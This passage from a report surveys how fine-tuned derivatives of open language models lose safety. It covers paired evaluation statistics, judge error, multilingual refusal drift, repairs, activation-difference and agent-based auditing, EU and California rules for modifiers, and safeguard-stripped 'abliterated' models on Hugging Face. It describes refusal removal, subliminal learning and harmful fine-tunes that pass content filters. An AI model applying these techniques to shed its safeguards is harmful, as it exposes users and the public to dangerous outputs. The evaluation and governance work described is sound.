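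If an audit finds that the original model can do something dangerous, nearly all of its derivatives may be able to do it too. Failing to find such an ability is weaker evidence that the derivatives lack it, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the auditor tried.

| What the audit of the original found | What one can say about derivatives | What one can't say |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses nearly all harmful requests | An unmodified copy should do the same on similar requests | That any fine-tuned version will refuse |
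| It can do a dangerous task once its refusals are suppressed | Someone can make a derivative that does the task with little training | That every derivative will do it when asked |
| It failed a dangerous task, and the auditor used only prompts | Very little, since it may lack the ability or be withholding it | That its derivatives lack the ability |
| It failed even with refusals suppressed, many attempts and a few training examples | Cheap fine-tuning probably won't bring the ability out | That longer training or new data can't teach it |
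| It stayed below a danger threshold after worst-case fine-tuning on a stated budget | Attackers with less skill, data and computing power will probably not exceed the threshold | That better-funded attackers or later methods won't |
| It lacks certain knowledge because of filtered pretraining data | Derivatives will lack it too, until someone supplies it in training, a prompt or a search tool | That the gap is permanent |
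| It has a bias or a security weakness | Many derivatives probably share it, so their makers should check | That all of them do, or to the same degree |
| It has no known flaw of a certain kind | A derivative is less likely to have inherited one | That fine-tuning, or text from a related model, didn't introduce one |

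## How should a fine-tuned model be evaluated?

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned an open model to summarise patient notes. The hospital has to test the fine-tuned model to find out whether it still refuses dangerous requests or has started to invent patients' test results. The most informative test compares the fine-tuned model with the original.

### Recording the lineage

A comparison needs a definite starting point, so the hospital should record the exact version of the original model, the training data, the training method and settings, and any later merging or quantisation. A name alone may not identify a model, since a developer can replace the files behind it. The hospital should also record which model, if any, generated the training data, because of the subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues found. SafeTune, the library that Seth and colleagues built, logs its training settings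 and labels each model it fine-tunes with the measured drop in refusals, so the next user knows what they are starting from.

Many organisations have no such record. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes organisations that download a fine-tuned model without its training recipe and must then decide whether to use it, repair it or leave it alone. A tool such as modelDNA can sometimes identify the parent model from the weights, but the training data usually stays unknown, which makes harmful fine-tuning much harder to detect.

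### Running the same tests on both models

Both models should get the same prompts, with the same standing instructions, sampling settings and judge. Otherwise a difference in scores may come from the test.

Suppose the hospital sends 200 unsafe requests to each model. The original complies with 10 of them (5%) and the derivative with 24 (12%), a rise of 7 percentage points. A different 200 requests would have given somewhat different numbers. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

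$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 1.6 to 12.4 points. The rise is probably real, but it could be trivial or very large.

The samples are not independent, however, because both models answered the same requests. Let *b* be the number of requests that only the derivative complied with, and *c* the number that only the original complied with. Requests that both models treated alike cancel out of the comparison. With *n* requests, the rise is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

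$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

The totals of 10 and 24 determine that *b* − *c* is 14, but they don't determine *b* + *c*. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

| Requests both models complied with | Only the derivative (*b*) | Only the original (*c*) | 95% interval for the rise | Chance of so uneven a split if fine-tuning made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
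| 8 | 16 | 2 | 3.0 to 11.0 points | 0.13% |
| 0 | 24 | 10 | 1.4 to 12.6 points | 2.4% |

The last column comes from the exact McNemar test. If fine-tuning made no difference, each request whose outcome changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. Under that assumption, 16 of 18 changes going the same way is much more surprising than 24 of 34. Pairing usually narrows the interval, because the two models tend to fail on the same requests. Pairing also gives the hospital a list of the requests whose outcome changed, which are the ones most worth reading.

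Even a perfect score doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the derivative refuses all of 300 unsafe requests. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still refuse them all with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital therefore can't rule out a rate just under 1% with 95% confidence. In general, *n* trials without a failure rule out only rates above roughly 3/*n* at that confidence level, and only for requests like those in the test.

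For the same reason, a test that detects no change may have missed one. In *Lost in Refusal*, harmless fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe answers in English by 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.8. If a company can tolerate a rise of at most 2 points, this result doesn't show that the model is within that limit. The company should choose its limit before testing and require the whole interval to lie below it. Running many tests creates the opposite problem of false alarms. If a model hasn't changed, 20 independent tests still have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" change at the usual 5% level.

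### Variation between runs

These intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for randomness in training or in the model's answers, which Fraser and colleagues measured. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of general instructions, repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each pass through the data. Further runs on answers that Llama had written itself brought the total to 150 versions. They scored each version by the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

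In the most extreme case, the same data and settings gave a score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. This 9-point gap is larger than the 7-point rise in the hospital's comparison. But every version trained on human-written answers fulfilled many more unsafe requests than its original model, so the broad finding did not depend on the seed.

Repeating the test on the same model also changed its score, generally by more for fine-tuned models than for originals. One fine-tuned Llama model rebuked a user who asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, then wrote the insult when given the same request again. The answers vary because of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on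 average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the claim. A hospital deciding whether to use one finished model has a fixed set of weights, so it needs to run each prompt several times but doesn't need to repeat the training. Someone who claims that a training recipe is safe, or who retrains every month, also needs to test models from several training runs.

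### Testing the task, general ability and safety together

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong when a tester measures only safety. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets, and tested each version on its task and on 1,840 unsafe requests. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

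One dataset, ARC, consists of school science questions, each answered with a single letter. Training Qwen3-4B on it raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 87%, but Llama Guard then labelled 49% of the model's answers to unsafe requests as harmful, up from 27%. The researchers read such answers and found that many were single letters. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and Llama Guard often labelled a meaningless "B" as unsafe. Damage can also make a model look safer, as may have happened in Hawkins and colleagues' study.

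Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a separate language model (GPT-2, in their study). For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>j</sub>, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln p_j\right)$$

If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. A sharp rise in perplexity after fine-tuning is a warning sign and a reason to read the answers before trusting any safety score, but unfamiliar medical terms could also cause it. The researchers also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the model will be given in use.

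Even when a model's answers are coherent, the choice of test can reverse the conclusion about its safety. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another list of unsafe requests. The choice of judge also matters, because a model can respond to an unsafe request without saying anything harmful, for example by explaining the risks. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for longer on general instructions, it complied with more unsafe requests, but Llama Guard classified fewer of its answers as harmful. An evaluator should report both compliance and harmfulness, and decide which matters for the intended use.

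A model can also become useless by refusing too much, so a safety test needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Han and Takahashi tested public derivatives from the Llama-3.2-1B family on unsafe requests, help with cyberattacks, harmless requests and general ability. The table shows how many points three models' scores differ from those of Meta's instruction-following version, with positive numbers indicating better results.

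| Derivative | Unsafe requests | Help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| CyberXP Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |

CyberXP Agent's average over the four columns improved by 3.7 points, although it became slightly less safe and lost nearly 10 points of general ability. A model's name is not a reliable guide either. A model labelled "Abliterated", which normally means someone has removed its refusals, did only 1.9 points worse on unsafe requests.

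### Testing in the language and setting of use

*Lost in Refusal* reports damage that an English test would miss. The study fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, then gave it 291 unsafe requests in each language. The classifier Qwen3Guard flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean answers and 17.9% of the derivative's, averaged over three training runs. The study detected no change in English.

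To test whether poor Korean training data was the cause, the researchers removed all of it and trained again. The Korean rate still rose to about 18%. Refusals also fell by 9.3 points in Swahili, which was never in the training data. A company should therefore test its model in every language its users will write in, including those missing from its dataset.

The rest of the test setup should also match how the model will be used, including its standing instructions, search tools and temperature. If the company will run a compressed version, the test should use that version. Storing Tiny Aya's weights in one 4-bit format raised the flagged rate by 2.9 points across four languages before any fine-tuning, while another 4-bit format made no detected difference. Evaluators should also check whether limits on answer length affect the result. In the Tiny Aya test, the initial limit cut off 34%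 of the original model's Korean answers but only 8% of a fine-tuned version's. Regenerating the unfinished answers with a higher limit hardly changed the result.

### How far to trust an automated judge

A classifier makes mistakes, and one might hope that these cancel out when it judges both models. They do so only if it makes the same mistakes about each. Let *h* be the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

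$$m = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Suppose *s* is 90% for both models and the true rate rises from 5% to 10%. If *f* stays at 2%, the measured rate rises from 6.4% to 10.8%, or 4.4 points. But if the derivative's new writing style raises *f* to 6%, the measured rate rises to 14.4%, or 8 points.

The classifier seems to have overstated the rise in Korean too. Three native speakers from outside the team read answers from one training run without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, about 40% to 75% of the 14.1 points the classifier found in that run. Qwen3Guard also flagged 5.5 points more of the derivative's Korean answers to harmless requests. Subtracting this from the 12.7-point rise over all three runs leaves 7.2 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 12.4. That correction is rough, because nobody read the answers to the harmless requests, and some of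 the flagged ones may have been unsafe.

Readers make mistakes too. An author who read some of the same model's answers, also without knowing their source, did not detect a rise. For a second model, Granite 4.1, two readers detected a rise and two did not, so the researchers call the rise likely but not established. An evaluator should use at least two readers, hide which model wrote each answer, and report how often the readers agree.

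The researchers also tested whether any change to the weights would have the same effect. They made two random changes, each as large as the real fine-tuning update in every part of the network. The real update raised the Korean rate by 14.1 points. The random changes moved it by +0.3 and −0.3 points, so the researchers detected no rise from them. This fits the geometry Springer and colleagues describe.

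The control shows that the size of the change can't explain the rise. General damage still could, because fine-tuning lowered the model's general task score and the random changes didn't. To address this, the researchers fine-tuned the model to summarise news. It got better at summaries, and the share of its Korean answers to unsafe requests that the classifier flagged still rose by 4.5 points. But its general task score fell again, so damage may still be part of the explanation.

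As a different control, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. The training procedure was the same, but the answers contained little that was new to the model. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with human-written answers, so the content or style of those answers, not the training procedure, caused most of the increase.

### Retesting after a repair

When a team tries to fix a problem, it creates another derivative model. The team needs to know more about that model than whether it improved on the test that revealed the problem.

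*Lost in Refusal* tested a repair that added five copies each of 47 refusals from the original model to the training data. The share of Korean answers the classifier flagged fell from between 15% and 19% to between 6% and 9%, depending on the run. But the repaired model refused 13% to 15% of harmless English requests, compared with 6% to 7% without the repair and 9.6% for the original model. The added refusals came from the same benchmark as the test, though from different prompts, and the repair also worked on a second benchmark. No person read the repaired models' answers, so the flagged rate may have fallen simply because the classifier favours the wording of explicit refusals.

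Other repairs reduce the model's abilities. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished LoRA update to preserve the effects of safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics, the safest repaired version reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. Another version kept nearly all the accuracy and still reduced harmful answers to 3.2%. For Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, even the safest repaired version gave harmful answers slightly more often than the unrepaired one and was 10 percentage points less accurate.

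A repair can also help against one kind of attack and not another. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, write the original model's refusal direction into the derivative's weights. In a preliminary test on a medical model, this reduced one automated attack's success rate from 31% to 4%, but another's rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. The second change is small, but a team that tested only the first attack would have missed it. Chhabra and colleagues therefore test for general and medical safety, medical knowledge, coherence and false refusals.

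### Comparing the models' activations

Prompts can reveal only the behaviour that testers think to ask about. If testers have the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model, they can also look for traces of the fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they take the average difference between the activations in a middle layer:

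$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{derivative}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right]$$

They then translate this difference into related words, or add a multiple of it to the derivative model's activations and see what the model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, one model trained on risky financial advice pitched high-growth stocks.

To measure how useful these clues are, the researchers gave them to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 narrowly trained models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got a high mark on the details for only 30% of the models.

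The method works because narrow training data shares a theme across every example, and the model learns to represent that theme even when processing unrelated text. Broad training, such as ordinary chat tuning, leaves little or no such trace. An auditor can therefore use a clear trace to decide what to test next, but the absence of one is not evidence of safety. Most of the 33 models were also built for research, and Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unusually easy to interpret.

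Some researchers also compare models by training a tool to list the features in each and then looking for features that only one model has. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), some of these apparent differences come partly from how the researchers trained the tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that it is hard to attribute a feature to fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens, which shows the words that fine-tuning made more likely. For a model trained on two subjects, this method could separate the two.

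Nobody can yet say which of these methods is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers scored one leading method by the suspicious inputs it caught, and Minder and colleagues' method by how well an agent described each model, so the published figures can't be compared.

### AI agents as auditors

A company that runs a fine-tuning service has the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave all three to an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, which investigated each fine-tuning job and rated its risk from 0 to 10. They ran 20 separate audits on each of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes. The datasets for the harmful ones had all passed ordinary content filters. The table shows how often the agent caught the harmful fine-tunes at three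 false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| All tools, including safety tests adapted to the data | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

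The first row shows why a missing training record matters so much. An agent found almost nothing when it could only question the models. When it had all the tools, it caught each of the eight kinds of harmful fine-tuning at least some of the time, and it could often explain what the training was for. It did worst on subliminal learning from lists of numbers.

The headline detection rate of 56.2% depends on allowing one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models, a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the company allows none, detection falls to 6.2%. One false alarm in 100 audits is also consistent with a true rate of more than 5%, and those audits covered only five models. Pooling ten audits looks more reliable, since detection hardly changes between the columns.

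Some false alarms were arguably correct. The agent gave high scores to some models trained on harmless data because it had found real weaknesses in their refusals, a case of safety drift without bad intent. A company looking for attackers would count these scores as errors, but a customer would probably want to know about the weaknesses.

False alarms also matter more when harmful jobs are rare. Suppose one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious and a company audits 100,000 jobs. At the published rates, the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 19 would be right. The agent is accurate enough to choose which jobs a person should examine, but not to ban customers automatically. A basic audit, limited to reading the data and questioning the models, cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning.

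### What a small team can afford

Most of the basic comparison takes little money or time. The main fine-tuning runs in *Lost in Refusal* ran on one laptop, and the study's rented computing cost about $40 in total. One reader marked 640 answers in less than two hours. A small team can therefore run a few hundred unsafe requests through both models in each language it serves, add harmless requests and a test of the intended task, and spend an afternoon reading the answers.

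Manual review should start with the requests on which the classifier's verdict changed. In *Lost in Refusal*, one reader found a net increase of 16 unsafe answers among these 53 requests and a net increase of one among the other 172. Reviewers still need to read a random sample of the rest, because the classifier may have misjudged both models in the same way. After that, the team's money is better spent on a second reader or a repeat of the test than on another benchmark.

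A model that advises on drug doses or controls equipment needs more extensive testing. Clinicians or engineers have to check whether its answers are correct, which a general safety classifier can't do. Testers should also include people who try to make the model fail over long conversations, since tests made of single requests cover only the simplest kind of misuse. They should sample each answer several times, use more than one judge, and examine the training data and activations as well as the answers. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the evaluation should also include worst-case fine-tuning.

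Even with a generous budget, adding more prompts to a test has limits. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many prompts, and ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a single failure. A model that handles 1,000 such requests a day at a hospital could pass that test and still fail about once a day, so the hospital would also have to monitor the model in use.

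## Who has to test a derivative model?

A hospital may have no legal duty to compare its fine-tuned model with the original or to keep monitoring it in use. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier models put their heaviest duties on companies that train very large models, and identify those companies by the amount of computation they use. Nearly all fine-tuning uses far too little computation to meet the laws' thresholds.

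### The European one-third rule

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models (roughly, foundation models) and another for the AI systems built with them. The rules for models apply only to the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes the new model's provider.

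Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier counts as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications).

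If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission uses a fixed figure. For an original with systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose starting at 10²³.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. In April 2026, the Commission's help desk for the Act still gave the same rule and fallback figures. An amending regulation took effect that July, but *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to the rule on modifiers. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026)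 reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would also raise the fallback figure for modifiers of the most advanced models.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. The remaining duties depend on the original model and on how the modifier releases the new one.

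| Modification | What the rules for models require of the modifier |
|---|---|
| Less than a third of the original's computation | Normally nothing |
| More than a third, original without systemic risk | Document the changes, including test results; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the new training data |
| The same, released under a free and open licence | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data |
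| More than a third, original with systemic risk | All the duties in the second row, under any licence; notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |

Only the last row explicitly requires the modifier to test whether the model is dangerous. A company could retrain an ordinary open model on trillions of tokens, become its provider and still have to give the Commission only documentation of the change.

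Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaching these duties, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

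### How much fine-tuning would it take?

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, the network does about two operations per weight to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

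Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 5 million tokens, about as much text as forty books. This takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶), or 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³, so the company would need to do a million times as much fine-tuning to reach it.

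The model's size has no effect on this ratio:

$$\frac{6ND_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{6ND_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

For full fine-tuning, then, the rule depends on whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much text as the original developer, which here means more than 5 trillion tokens. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given dataset takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed number of operations would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. LoRA makes the threshold a little harder to reach because it skips most of the work of calculating changes to the frozen weights.

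In this example, the fallback figure of 3.3 × 10²² operations is stricter. A modifier who could not estimate the original model's computation would reach it after about 700 billion tokens, a seventh of the amount allowed to someone who knew the true figure. That gives modifiers a reason to find out the true figure, but 700 billion tokens is still far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Even O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore missing biological knowledge used 300 million tokens, less than a two-thousandth of that amount.

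A modifier who uses another model to generate private training data must count the computation spent generating it, but not the computation spent training the other model. The guidelines do not specify whether one company's modifications add up over time. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total in case they do. If two unrelated companies modify a model one after the other, each using a fifth of the original's training computation, neither reaches the one-third threshold, although together they have used 40%.

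### What compute does not measure

An obvious objection to the one-third rule is that computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. If those examples came to 5,000 tokens, a single pass over them in the 8-billion-weight model would use a billionth of the threshold amount of computation. Merging models and "abliteration", which removes refusals by editing the weights directly, also take almost no computation. But someone who trained a model on 6 trillion tokens of harmless Finnish text would be a provider even if the model's safety had not changed.

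The European Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. But a developer can work out the amount of computation before training starts, whereas a rule based on behaviour would require developers to test a model before they knew whether they were obliged to. The Commission also wanted to exempt most modifiers. It explains in its questions and answers on the guidelines that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". In the guidelines, it acknowledges that few current modifications may reach the threshold and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

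This is a good reason not to make a hospital document a model's entire training history, but a weaker reason to impose no safety requirements, because the hospital could run a paired comparison on a few hundred prompts for very little money. The Commission chose one threshold for duties with very different costs.

The rule could cover modifications that use less than a third of the original model's training computation. That threshold is only an indicator, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from one of the most advanced models arguably changes its systemic risk. But the European Commission also says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the threshold, so it is unlikely to pursue smaller modifications.

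Treating the removal of refusals as a change in systemic risk has a second difficulty. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from the systemic-risk class, because the model poses the risk with or without them. On that view, someone who removes the safeguards has exposed a risk that the original developer already had to assess. The Commission also justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which it can test through worst-case fine-tuning.

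For ordinary models, it is unclear who is responsible for small modifications. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. The Act does not require modifiers to report anything to the original provider, so Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports, permit audits and recover the cost of fines. These terms suit a company with a few dozen business customers but are hard to reconcile with open weights, because the Act counts a licence as free and open only if people may use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission does allow narrow restrictions for safety.

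Fine-tuning services are another uncertain case. The customer chooses the data, but the company holds the weights and runs the training. The Commission decides case by case which of them modified the model, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the company is judged to have modified it, the result is another version of the company's own model and is covered by its existing duties.

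### Duties that come with use

A fine-tuner who isn't covered by the rules for models may still have duties under the rules for AI systems, which depend on what a system is for. The strictest rules apply to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its data properly, keep records, allow for human oversight, make the system accurate and robust, and pass a conformity assessment before release. Organisations that use the system must assign its oversight to people with the right training and authority.

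CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains that someone whose modification produces a high-risk system may also become its new provider. No computing threshold applies, so a recruiter who fine-tuned a chat model on 500 past hiring decisions and used it to rank applicants could have to do far more testing than a laboratory that retrained the same model on a trillion tokens of poetry.

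This part of the Act fits the evidence on safety drift better, because it requires the finished system to be tested in its intended use. But most of it is not yet in force. According to Mayer Brown, the July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as employment and education to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Until then, a hospital that builds a fine-tuned model into such a device has to rely on existing medical law and its own judgement.

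Some duties already apply. Since August 2026, people who talk to a new chatbot must be told that it is an AI unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Providers and users of AI systems must also make sure that their staff understand the technology well enough. 2 December 2026 was the deadline for complying with a ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and those that a provider puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Someone who offers an image service built on a stripped model can't argue in their defence that the modification was small.

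### California and the federal proposals

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, uses an absolute threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's level for systemic risk, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* notes. Training the 8-billion-weight model in the example took about 1/140 of California's threshold.

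As enacted, SB 53 adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. The company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, and another for any substantially modified version.

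The statute treats fine-tuning by someone else differently. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10²⁰. The model is above the threshold, but on the natural reading of the statute the start-up isn't a frontier developer, because another company did almost all of the training. The start-up could therefore remove all of the model's refusals without having to report to California.

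The EU and California therefore reach much the same result with different rules. California's is easier to apply because a company doesn't have to work out what share of the computation it contributed. The EU's rule would at least cover a company that extensively retrained a smaller model.

Federal proposals to regulate frontier AI were still pending in December 2026, so they imposed no duties on anyone who modifies a model. Whether a federal law covered modifiers would also depend largely on how it counted computation. If it included the computation used to train the original model, a student who fine-tuned a very large open model on a few hundred examples could become a frontier developer. Hardly any modifiers would be covered if it counted only their own computation. A law could avoid both results by attaching duties to particular acts, such as offering a model for medical use or distributing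 one without its safeguards.

### What the documentation tells a modifier

Because modifiers have so few legal duties, much depends on what the original developer tells them. Developers mainly share this information in the model card, a page that describes a model and accompanies its files. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

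| What accompanied the model | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 21.2% |

The 75.2% is less reassuring than it looks because many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it or when it failed. A modifier can't run the same tests on a derivative without those details. Cards also rarely disclose which other models wrote or graded the training data. Documentation depended mainly on the developer, with Meta's and Google's cards mentioning safety topics more often than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. More popular models did not have better documentation.

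The figure for use policies depends on whether Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen is counted. The researchers left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting it would have nearly doubled the figure to about 40%. Leaving it out is reasonable, since a policy that users never see is unlikely to influence or bind them.

Even a visible policy may be hard to enforce. About 61% of the models came with permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow use for any purpose, so a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with the licence. These licences also rest on copyright, and it is doubtful that copyright protects model weights. Tse and colleagues add that use restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads it again. The researchers who studied the cards propose licences written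 for open weights, together with a standard safety card that records a model's ancestry and test results. The card would be useful even if the licence were unenforceable, because people who modify models in good faith need this information more than they need a legal threat.

### Hosting sites

A hosting site is one of the few places where someone can see many derivatives at once. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the AI publication *Transformer*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". All three tags indicate that someone has removed the model's safeguards. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported that the site had more than 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

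Uploaders choose the tags themselves, so the count omits stripped models that nobody labelled. It probably also includes many copies of the same model in different formats. The count of 6,500 is about 1% of the roughly 624,000 derivatives with a recorded parent in February. That share is small, but one popular model can reach many people.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that does not refuse requests may have been designed for none of these purposes, so the policy does not clearly forbid it. In early October, the company took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions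 about the difference in treatment.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, which gave defenders some time to prepare but couldn't stop anyone from modifying the model afterwards. In September, Anthropic found that the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Anthropic also found, in a separate test, that the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

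Experts disagree about whether models stripped of their safeguards belong on the site. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from distributing ready-made versions to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely used tool for removing refusals, replied that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, and Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws. The article also reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risks, and that Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, wants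 developers to look for ways to customise models without removing every safeguard.

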